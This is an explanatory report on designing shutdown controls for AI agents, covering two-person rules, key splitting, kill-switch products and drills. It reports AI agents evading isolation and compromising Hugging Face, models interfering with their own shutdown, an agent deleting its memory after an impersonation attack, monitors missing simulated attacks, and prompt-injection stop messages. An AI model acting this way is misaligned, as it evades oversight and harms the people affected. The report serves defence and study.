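Another control in the catalogue, AC-3(10), lets people in designated roles override an access control under conditions set in advance, such as a threat to human life, and leaves a record for auditors. A company could use it to require two approvals for most shutdowns while letting a duty officer act alone in a defined emergency. However, anyone who steals the duty officer's account also gets the override, and the record is useful only after the shutdown.

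### What SL5 protects

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies AC-3(2) to the companies that build frontier models. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, a threat the paper describes as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The standard is a preliminary draft from March 2026. It reproduces NIST's text, including the warning about immediate responses, and adds guidance for AI. Organisations still choose which commands need two people, but should prioritise operations involving their most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. For operations on model weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearance levels. A written policy is not enough, so software or a split key must enforce the rule. Thiergart and colleagues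 consider the rule particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries.

SL5 does not require two people to shut a system down. None of its controls mentions an emergency shutdown, perhaps because the draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. It emphasises operations such as copying a model's weights, which can usually wait an hour for a second person and can't be undone once a thief has the copy. A shutdown may be needed within seconds, and an operator can reverse it by restarting the service. The draft does aim to protect availability, so a company could reasonably add "halt the entire model service" to its own list of two-person commands, but it would have to weigh the delay this adds in an emergency.

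### How a two-person stop works

In the service with 4,000 customers, an operator notices suspicious transfers at 10:20 and requests a stop. The request includes a unique number, exactly what to stop (for example, all payment agents or the whole service) and a reason. The operator signs it with a passkey on a work laptop, but this doesn't stop anything yet.

A control server sends the request to the other authorised staff. One of them opens it on a separate device, which displays the target and the reason from the signed request. Using a separate device stops malicious software on the operator's laptop from making a request and then approving it. This second approver should check the payment records independently, since the operator may be mistaken or lying. After the second approver signs, the server checks that both signatures cover the same request and belong to different people.

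The request also needs a time limit, perhaps ten minutes. Without one, an attacker who took over an approver's account a month later could complete an old request that had only one signature. If the limit passes without a second signature, the server discards the request and the agents keep running. A sensible design therefore calls more approvers if no second approver has responded after two or three minutes.

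If the second approval arrives at 10:26, the server stops the issuer from granting new tokens, revokes the existing ones and ends the running processes. By then, the agents have had six more minutes to send money than under a one-person rule.

Finally, the server writes the request, both approvals and the result to a log. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should also send copies to a system that neither approver controls. A related NIST control, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records the organisation has selected.

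### Splitting the shutdown key among three people

Anyone who takes over the control server can skip the second approval. One alternative is to make the agents' harnesses accept only a stop command signed with a particular key, and to give no single person the whole key. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

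To let any two of three holders recover the secret, the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the company randomly picks a slope of 3, the line is y = 5 + 3x. Each holder receives one point on the line.

| Holder | x | Share (y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 14 |

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and any two points are enough to find it. Holders A and C calculate the slope as (14 − 8)/(3 − 1) = 3 and the secret as 8 − 3 = 5. Holders B and C get a slope of 14 − 11 = 3 and a secret of 11 − (2 × 3) = 5.

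Without the other share, holder A knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 8), and lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, which ensures that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. With the prime 17 and a slope chosen at random from 0 to 16, each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits A's share with exactly one slope, so the share doesn't help A guess the secret.

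If any two of three shares are enough to shut a system down, the arrangement still works when one holder is asleep or has lost a share, while a thief still needs two shares. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain name system, protects a recovery key for that system by secret sharing. According to Pedersen, at least five holders must bring their shares together on smartcards. Gathering five people is reasonable for a rare recovery but far too slow for an emergency stop.

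Once two holders combine their shares, the complete key exists on one machine, and anyone who copies it can later stop the service without a second person. The company therefore has to replace the key after every use, including drills. It could instead use a threshold signature, in which each holder's device produces part of the signature and nobody assembles the key.

### How the rule fails

A two-person rule can fail if people collude or are threatened. The railway's two-lock safes failed in 1855 because railway employees helped a thief named Edward Agar, who made wax copies of both keys. In 2004 robbers threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, who both had keys to the vault, and stole £26.5 million. The rule means an attacker has to corrupt or threaten two people instead of one, which may deter an angry employee but is a small obstacle for a state.

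One person may also hold both accounts. Administrators often have an everyday account and a privileged one, and if the control server compares only account names, the same person can request a stop and approve it. Worse, an intruder who can create new administrators, as those in the Stryker attack did, may be able to create a second approver. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Microsoft advises companies to require multi-admin approval for changes to Intune roles as well as for device wipes. That helps, but Global Administrators have authority over a company's wider Microsoft system, so controls inside Intune may not be enough. An AI service should require two existing approvers to add a new one.

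If the second approver trusts the operator and taps "approve" without reading, the rule adds delay but no protection. Such blind approval is harder to prevent for a shutdown than for a payment, because in an emergency the company wants its approvers to answer quickly. Making the second person enter the whole command independently, as ISE-T does, prevents it but takes longer. A quicker option is to have the second approver type only the name of the system to be stopped.

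Both approvers probably sign in through the same company login service. An intruder who controls that service can log in as both of them. If the service fails, neither can approve a shutdown until the service works again. The company can reduce this dependence by giving approvers hardware keys that the control server recognises directly.

The rule also has to cover every other way of causing the same outage. For example, if one employee can suspend every agent in the register, that employee can halt the service within an hour without using the kill switch.

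### An agent that obeyed a copied name

A laboratory test from early 2026 shows how badly a shutdown can go when nobody verifies who requested it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

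One researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused their requests. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation from the new channel and treated the researcher as its owner.

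On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of its dealings with people. It also accepted a new name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash complied with a system shutdown, but in the screenshot's caption they describe only the start of preparations for one.

A single researcher took over the agent, Ash, by copying its owner's display name, without stealing an account or a key. This case supports better authentication of one approver more than it supports adding another, because a reliable check of one person's identity would have stopped the attack. If Ash had required two approvals but judged each by its display name, the researcher could have opened a second account and copied a second name. Shapira and colleagues propose putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's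 instructions, so that the check works in every channel, and they warn against relying on any identity without cryptographic or multi-factor authentication.

It also shows the danger of letting a language model decide whether a shutdown request is genuine. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules in a document the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "holiday" called Agent's Security Test Day, and Ash followed the new instructions by trying to get other agents to shut down. Checking the owner's identity would not have helped, because the attempts came from Ash. A control server outside the model would have rejected them unless the company had registered an agent as an approver.

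Requiring a second person helps when authentication works but the request is illegitimate, for instance because a thief has the owner's unlocked phone or the owner is the attacker. Someone with a single personal AI assistant can probably accept that risk, since a wrongful shutdown would harm few other people. For a service with 4,000 customers, that risk is the main reason to require a second approver.

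## The case for letting one person stop and requiring two to restart

In the service with 4,000 customers, waiting for the second approver gave the payment agents six more minutes to send money. Deochake's five test agents together would make about 1,400 tool calls in that time. The wait would be longer if the second approver did not answer promptly.

People who favour a one-person stop think that hesitation is the main danger in an emergency, so stopping should be easy and restarting hard. They would move the two-person rule to the restart, so that a missing approver leaves the system halted instead of running. NIST's caution about dual authorisation when someone must respond immediately is an argument against a two-person stop, but it hardly applies to a restart.

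### The emergency stop on a machine

Factories have long made machines easy to stop and required a deliberate action to restart them. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery such as presses, conveyors and robots, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop button must work at all times, be within easy reach of the people at the machine, and override every other function. The worker doesn't have to log in, give a reason or ask a supervisor. Depending on the machine, the button either cuts the power at once or brakes the moving parts to a halt and then cuts the power.

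Restarting takes longer. The stop stays in force until someone resets the button by hand. The reset must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command, because whoever resets the button may not be able to see a colleague whose arm is still inside the machine on the far side. ISO 13850 doesn't require a second person for either the reset or the start command, so requiring two approvals to restart an AI system goes beyond the standard.

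The comparison with AI is imperfect because someone has to walk up to a factory button to misuse it, and usually stops only the machinery nearby, whereas someone with a stolen login could stop 4,000 businesses from another continent. "Within anyone's reach" therefore has to mean something narrower for an agent. The provider could give each customer's accountant a button for that customer's own agent, and its duty staff a button for the whole service.

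The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protections, never a replacement. The nearest thing to a guard in the invoice system is a credential that can't be used to pay an unknown account.

### Sealing and unsealing HashiCorp Vault

HashiCorp Vault, which companies use to store keys and issue short-lived credentials, is also easier to stop than to restart. One operator with a sufficiently privileged account can "seal" it with a single command. Vault then discards from memory the key it needs to read its own data, and stops issuing secrets. In the standard setup, several people must each enter a share of a key to unseal it. Vault splits that key by Shamir's method at installation, by default into five shares, any three of which are enough.

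An intruder with one stolen administrator account can cause an outage by sealing Vault but can't unseal it, because that takes three key shares.

If Vault issues the invoice system's tokens, sealing Vault stops every renewal. The bank still accepts existing tokens until they expire, so the operator also has to end the processes.

Companies can also lose the quorum without noticing. They can configure Vault to have a cloud service unlock its key, so that a server that crashes comes back by itself. This is sensible for availability, but anyone who can restart the server can then unseal Vault without finding three people. An administrator who keeps all five shares can also unseal it alone.

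### What a restart should require

Stopping the invoice agent doesn't establish whether it is safe to run again. The legal scholar Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that laws and policies on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting it. OpenAI advises businesses to document what they require before each agent in production resumes. Reasonable requirements are evidence of what caused the problem, fresh credentials, two approvals and a staged return.

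Without the evidence, a restarted agent is likely to run into the same problem, because the invoice with the hidden text is still in the inbox and the agent will read it again. Investigators need to find the message, remove it, trace the resulting payments, and show that a test copy of the agent no longer obeys similar text. A partial diagnosis isn't enough. In the run-up to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rebuilt a shared server that its test agents had misused, and within two days agents were reaching the internet through the new one. The leaders handling the repair had not realised that agents were using the server to exchange messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

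The issuer should then cancel all ten tokens, along with whatever the harness uses to renew them, and give new ones only to newly started processes. If some service can't confirm the cancellation, the restart has to wait until the last old token expires, at 11:20 at the latest. New credentials won't help if the attacker's instruction is still in notes the agent saved before the stop, so the company should clear those notes or restore a copy from before the invoice arrived.

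One of the two people who approve a restart should come from the team that investigated, and the other from the business that depends on the agent. A finance manager at the end of the month is under pressure to get payments running, and an investigator under less pressure can refuse. The signed request should name the exact version of the agent and its permissions. Otherwise, someone could get approval for an agent that only reads invoices and then start one that pays them.

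The return itself can go in stages, with new approvals before the agent regains the power to pay by itself.

| Stage | What the invoice agent may do | What staff check before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read invoices and match them against orders | The matches are right and no bank details have changed |
| 2 | Prepare payments for a person to release | The person has had no reason to reject one |
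| 3 | Pay small amounts to accounts the company has paid before | The bank's records agree with the agent's |
| 4 | Do all its former work | |

OpenAI went through a larger version of this in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided which workloads could resume one by one, giving priority to safety and alignment work. By 18 August some were running again, but many involving Astra, its most capable upcoming model, were still paused. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but didn't say how many people would have to approve a restart.

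In September OpenAI proposed a stricter test. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration.

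### The button nobody pressed

An easy way to stop a machine helps only if someone uses it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez writes that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without any of them pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

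Using that button took no permission, login or expertise, so letting anyone use a control doesn't ensure that someone will. The video can't show why each rider walked past. Some may not have noticed the button, and others may have assumed that help was coming. The two who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to act, which suggests that the button didn't occur to them. A rider who did think of it might have hesitated because a sudden stop can injure people on the steps.

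Unlike a commuter, an operator on duty has the job of watching the agent, but the operator also has more to lose. An operator who halts 4,000 businesses on the last day of the month will have to explain it, while one who waits for more information can usually defend waiting.

Training can deal with part of this. Staff should practice pressing the button in a drill before they need to, and OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A written threshold also helps. If the rule is to stop the agent after three payments to accounts added that day, the operator only has to count the payments. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, even if it turns out to be unnecessary, and should keep that promise the first time a stop costs it money.

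On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops unless the leader resolves the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, and no worker has to decide alone to stop the line.

### Stops that happen unless someone objects

OpenAI adopted a partial version of this rule for its research in August 2026. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two periods can add up to an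 hour, which is also the lifetime of a token in the invoice system.

A responder who is unsure should therefore stop the run, which reverses the usual pressure to wait. But a person still has to stop it, so the agent keeps running if everyone sleeps through the alert. In August, OpenAI was working on software to end an evaluation when nobody responds within a short time. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

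A case from 20 September shows why the company wants them. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent in training first got a query past its network restrictions. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The August rule gives responders a fifth of that time to rule out a false alarm after a severe alert. Almost all the delay came after a person knew about the problem.

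OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from cached permissions, which can also keep a revoked token working at the bank's gateway. Depending on the risk, the monitoring system can raise an alert or pause the job. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the system is working again.

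Control Room makes the stop fast, but where people still make the decision, the 30 minutes they take matter far more than Control Room's 35 seconds. Where the monitor triggers the stop, the stop depends on what the monitor detects. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives figures from Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, which the company published with its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the monitoring may catch ordinary failures more often. Even so, people need a way to stop the system when no alarm has gone off.

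OpenAI's advice to business customers is more cautious than its own plans. The company tells them to limit automated response to "pre-approved, well-bounded containment actions" and to leave material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. The two positions are partly compatible. Pausing one research job is a bounded action, and OpenAI mostly loses time and computing power, while an automatic stop at a customer might delay wages. The positions conflict over severe incidents, which are often ambiguous in the first half hour. OpenAI advises customers to keep a person in charge at that point, but its own plan would allow an autonomous shutdown. A business could approve a small automatic action in advance, such as suspending payments to new accounts when their total passes a limit, and leave a full shutdown to its staff.

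### Sabotage, false alarms and the cost of a pause

Making the service easy to stop also makes it easy to sabotage, and a difficult restart increases the damage. If the service has to go through the full restart procedure, a single stop command from a stolen login may interrupt customers' payments for several days instead of a few hours. If a monitor can stop the agent automatically, an attacker may not need a login. Anyone who can email the agent an invoice with a crude hidden instruction might be able to trigger the monitor, and could do so again as soon as the agent restarted. Staff who have already lifted twenty pauses caused by false alarms will probably lift the next one without reading the alert.

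Supporters of easy stops reply that a narrow, reversible pause, such as holding payments to one unfamiliar bank account for half an hour, will rarely hurt anybody. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, already lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and alerts the user, who can review the session and resume it after a false alarm.

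The reply works only if the pause is reversible. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes an automatic stop that affects one conversation but offers no general way to resume it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can flag legitimate activity. A developer whose agent stops halfway through a batch of invoices has to compare its actions with the intended work and review any changes already made. A status of "paused" confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so developers still have to check whether the agent stopped. Some requests trigger an alert without an automatic stop, and the monitor doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface.

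Even a reversible stop can be expensive and delay work. OpenAI's measures in the summer of 2026 included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It writes that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A company can meet much of the objection by matching the restart procedure to the size and cause of the stop. One duty officer could pause a single customer's payments, and a colleague could lift the pause after confirming a false alarm. The full procedure would apply if investigators found signs of a compromise or the stop covered the whole service. Letting the user alone resume a session, as in OpenAI's long-running product, is reasonable for a coding task but risky for payments, because an attacker may have fooled the user.

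A thief could still write a script to pause all 4,000 customers one after another. The control server could prevent that by requiring a second approver after, say, ten pauses in an hour. But a real attack that spread from customer to customer would reach the same limit, and the duty officer would have to wait for a colleague while the eleventh customer's money went out.

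## The case against relying on any single switch

A stop order has to reach everything the agent is doing, whether one person or two people give it. When the operator of the invoice system ended the lead agent's process at 10:20, a payment sub-agent on another server kept running, and the bank still had a transfer to send at 15:00. People who distrust any single switch regard such partial stops as normal. An agent's work runs across a model, sub-agents, tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so halting one part can leave the rest running.

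Perez compares stopping an agent with stopping an escalator, a process plant and a railway. An escalator needs only a button, but operators have to shut down a process plant in a set order, and halting one train affects others on the railway. Agents are harder to stop than any of these because control over them is divided among many parties, and because a capable agent may work around attempts to stop it.

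For the same article, two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. The general rate may be lower, since a system that somebody stops early is less likely to cause a reported incident. Where agents went unstopped, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them rather than the legal authority. In the invoice case, too, the operator had the authority to stop the sub-agent but no command that reached it.

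### Where an operator can intervene

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and the model provider can refuse to do it. OpenAI's Control Room works this way. The agent then gets no new decisions from the model, but its harness can still carry out requests the model has already made, and its tokens remain valid. Some businesses also set the harness to switch to another company's model when the first one fails, and such a harness would treat the refusal as an ordinary outage and switch. If the business runs an open model on its own machines, no outside provider can stop inference.

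A shutdown applied at the model level can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Whoever runs the server can end the harness, which halts the tasks it is running. Server software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, so the operator has to turn off the automatic restart as well. Sub-agents in other processes keep running, as do any jobs the agent has already handed to an outside service.

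The credential issuer, which the business usually controls, can refuse to issue new tokens, but the agent can still use each existing token until it expires. Refusing new tokens also doesn't affect credentials from other issuers. If the invoice agent holds a fixed key for a document-scanning service, it can keep using that service.

A tool gateway is a program that passes an agent's requests on to outside services. A business may run its own gateway, and a bank or software supplier may have one in front of its service. Blocking the agent at a gateway immediately stops new actions through it, even those with valid tokens, though the model may keep producing requests and the harness may keep retrying them. The agent can still use any tool it can reach by another route.

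Network staff or the cloud provider can cut the machine's connections, including routes the gateway misses. The program still runs, though, and can change files on the same machine. If the staff block only traffic leaving the company, agents on the company's network can still exchange messages. If they block everything, the operator may lose the remote connection needed to see what the agent is doing.

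Switching off the computing hardware stops every program on it. The owner can do this, or the cloud company if the machine is rented. It is the surest way to stop one machine, but it destroys any evidence held in memory, and some cloud systems automatically start a replacement when a machine fails. The model runs on different chips, which may be serving thousands of other customers, and only the model provider or its data centre can switch those off.

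### What each stop does to the invoice agent

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on two servers it owns and rents the model. At 10:20 the operator uses just one of these controls. The payment sub-agent runs on the second server and has a token that expires at 11:05.

| Control used at 10:20 | Effect on the payment sub-agent | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model inference | Makes the payments the model has already requested, then waits | The model provider, or the company by closing its own account |
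| Lead agent's harness | None, because the sub-agent has its own process | The company |
| Credential issuer | Can pay until 11:05 | The company |
| The company's tool gateway | Can't pay, but keeps trying | The company |
| Network connections of both servers | Can't reach the bank or the model | The company's network staff |
| Power to both servers | Stops | The company |

None of these steps, not even cutting the power, cancels the transfer due at 15:00 or stops a thief who has copied the token. Only the bank can reject that token before 11:05, and the company needs the bank's systems or staff to cancel a transfer the bank has already accepted.

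A full stop therefore takes several steps. The operator should block the issuer before ending the ten processes, because a harness that restarts halfway through could otherwise get a new token. Meanwhile, the bank can revoke the existing tokens and cancel pending transfers, if the operator can reach someone there.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Unlike the invoice company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did not know whose agents were attacking it in July 2026. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Perez, drawing on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators, writes that the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and got onto the open internet, and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging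 Face's systems.

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it had no control over the model, the harnesses or the computers the agents ran on. OpenAI controlled all three, but did not connect its agents with the intrusion for four days. If Hugging Face had needed OpenAI to shut the agents down, it would have waited at least that long. This is strong evidence for defences that the attacked service can use without the agent's operator. But Hugging Face's block protected only Hugging Face, and an agent that one company shuts out can try another.

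The incident also shows the risk of treating agents as separate when planning a shutdown. An operator who believed the 1,200 agents were isolated might have halted only the one that looked suspicious, leaving the others to continue its work.

### Kill switches on sale and on paper

Security companies now sell products called "kill switches", but the name can cover very different things. On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released an AI Kill Switch. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the version available that day cuts an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway for AI traffic, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. The harness keeps running and its tokens stay valid. An agent that reaches its model without going through a connected gateway would keep its access.

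CrowdStrike (2026) claims in the summary of its autumn release that its switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. But EconoTimes reported that CrowdStrike was still developing termination on the machines where agents run, and had given no date for it. It was also still developing controls across cloud services, identities, business applications and browsers. A customer who reads only the summary might believe that the switch already does all this. The summary gives no figures for speed or reliability.

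*Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a CrowdStrike press release in which "an authorized administrator" triggers the stop and the system logs it, so the stop leaves a record but needs only one person. The article also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" and says its value depends on how fast someone detects the problem, which environments it covers, and whether the attacker has also compromised the security system.

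According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets users choose how much to stop, from one request up to a whole company account. MuleSoft's parent company, Salesforce, also sells Omni Gateway, a control plane for agents, meaning software that manages them. The Japanese news site クラウド Watch reports in *Salesforce、「MuleSoft Agent Fabric」の新機能と「MuleSoft Omni Gateway」を提供* (2026) that the stated purpose of the wider product range is to help companies move agents from trials into live use safely and efficiently. A buyer would still need to know how long each kind of stop takes, and whether stopping an agent also stops the sub-agents it has started on other servers.

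*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research design that goes further than either product in combining controls. Its platform runs a company's agents and governs them along the lines of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. To act outside the platform, an agent puts a request in a queue. A single tool gateway takes the request, checks it against the rules, carries it out if they allow it and logs the result. The network blocks all other outgoing traffic, so an agent can't simply avoid the gateway.

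Each high-risk agent also has a "shadow" monitor, which uses a different model to review the agent's planned actions. If the monitor raises a critical alert, a governing program adds a network rule that cuts off outgoing traffic. If an agent seriously misuses a tool, the same program isolates it and revokes its access tokens. AAGATE therefore covers the harness, credentials, gateway and network, but not the hardware.

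Huang and colleagues call the network rule a "millisecond kill-switch" but report no measurement of it. Even if the rule takes effect that quickly, the monitor must first detect the problem, which could take much longer. The gateway may also carry out requests that the agent made before the stop, unless staff clear the queue before they lift the block.

### Stopping somebody else's agent

A company in Hugging Face's position can't reach an attacking agent's model or harness, but it controls what the agent reads on its website. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a message on a web page can make an agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, uses indirect prompt injection as a defence.

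In one test, web-browsing agents received 550 harmful requests, worded in ways that tend to get past a model's refusals. The requests fell into eight categories, including collecting personal details and scanning a site for weaknesses. The second page each agent opened contained a stop message. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and on a version of Qwen without its safety training. In one setup the agents had standing instructions to ignore any stop message they found on a page.

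The main score leaves out runs in which the model refused before it saw the message. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 requests before seeing the message and halts after seeing it in 30 of the other 60, the score is 50%. Lee and colleagues also ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 to see whether the messages disrupted honest agents.

| Stop message | Harmful agents that halted on reading it, average | Harmless tasks completed |
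| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, with wording found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of text | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard's best result was 98.11%, against agents that used Grok-4.3 and could process images. It averaged 16.4% against agents told to ignore such messages. The legal warning halted 73% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents but almost none of those on the Qwen model without safety training. An attacker can choose the model and write its instructions, so the low figures are a better guide to what a determined attacker's agent would do.

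Results in real use would probably be lower still, because Lee and colleagues made sure that the agents saw the message. An agent on the open web might skip the page containing the message or drop it when shortening the text. They also ran each combination only once, and recorded whether the agent halted rather than whether it did any damage.

The effect on legitimate agents is the larger obstacle. A supplier that put AutoGuard on every page of its website would turn away most legitimate invoice agents. Lee and colleagues suggest using the messages only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads, but invoice agents have to use payment pages.

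A more basic problem is that stop messages conflict with ordinary security. A business tries to make its agent ignore instructions hidden in invoices and web pages, and an agent that does so reliably should also ignore a stranger's stop message. Such messages may be worth trying against an intruder when nothing else is available. For its own agent, a business has better options in its harness, credential issuer and gateway, which don't depend on the model complying.

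### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Tests have found some models interfering with their own shutdown. The stop mechanism, the credential issuer and the approvers' accounts must therefore be beyond the agent's reach. This also protects against an attacker who has hijacked the agent, so companies need it even if they expect their models to cooperate.

The invoice agent could reach the controls by routes nobody planned. It reads email, and if it can open the accounts department's shared mailbox, it can open any password-reset message that arrives there for an approver. If it works on the laptop an approver uses to sign stop requests, it may be able to tamper with what the approver sees. A coding agent with permission to edit the harness could remove the lines that carry out a stop command, perhaps because it mistook them for unused code.

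To find such routes, the company can list every credential the agent holds and work out what each one lets the agent change, including the login service, the register of agents and the software that installs updates on the control server. It should then do the same for whatever those systems can change. If a route reaches the stop mechanism, removing one permission may be enough to close that route. Running the control server and the issuer in a separate cloud account, with different administrators, makes such routes less likely.

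Operators also need a separate channel for stop requests. If they send these requests through the chat service that the agents use, a runaway agent can flood it, and a network block on the agents may cut off the operators too.

### More parts to fail, and how to test them

Critics of layered controls reply that every extra control is another part to maintain and another target. Different controls also don't back each other up if a complete stop needs all of them. Suppose it needs four, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four then work only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the company adds a second, equally reliable and independent way of doing each job, the chance that a job fails drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the complete stop works 99% of the time. But the company then has eight mechanisms to maintain. If each causes one wrongful stop every four years on average,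 the business will suffer two a year.

The calculation also overstates how much backups help, because they are often less independent than they look. Two stop commands that rely on the same login service will both fail if that service fails.

A control that reaches every machine can do serious damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the program it installs on customers' computers, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The AI Kill Switch that CrowdStrike describes relies on the same sensor to terminate agents.

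This objection is a good reason not to add controls just to have more of them, but a weaker reason to go back to one switch, because no single switch in the invoice example reaches the bank. A company can keep the number down by choosing controls that cover different gaps, for example at the issuer, the harness and the bank's gateway, but it can find out whether they work only by using them.

Regular drills are the practical way to test a shutdown. For the invoice system, staff could start all ten agents on a copy connected to a dummy bank. They would put a copied token on an outside machine, leave a transfer waiting in the dummy bank's queue, and start one extra sub-agent missing from the inventory. Someone would then order a stop, and a log that the agents can't alter would record every request that any service accepts afterwards.

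The drill should measure the time from the order to the last accepted request at each service, which may be seconds at the gateway and most of an hour for a copied token that nobody revoked. It should also produce a list of anything still running that staff did not expect. The extra sub-agent tests whether they can find such things. Staff should then repeat the drill with a different control switched off each time, to see whether the others make up for it. Such a drill might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed during OpenAI's training run of 20 September.

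Some drills should happen at night, with only on-call staff, and include phoning the bank and the model provider. A copy of the system can also differ from the real one in ways nobody has noticed. The company can check for such differences by occasionally stopping, at a quiet hour, a live agent that only reads documents.

The test agents should have instructions to keep working after an error, as in Deochake's experiment, because an agent that gives up at the first refusal can make a weak control look sound. The company also needs a new drill whenever it gives the agent another tool or supplier, because the old stop order may not reach that tool or supplier.

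## How many people should a shutdown take? Errors and delay compared

Drills also show how often an authorised person answers a call in time. With that figure and a few others, a company can calculate what each approval rule would cost it. The error rates, costs and human response times used here are illustrative.

### Two kinds of error under four rules

Suppose a monitor alerts the people authorized to stop the invoice agent. Let p be the chance that any given person fails to act in time when the alert is real, and q the chance that any given person orders a stop when the alert is false. Take p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, and assume for now that people make mistakes independently.

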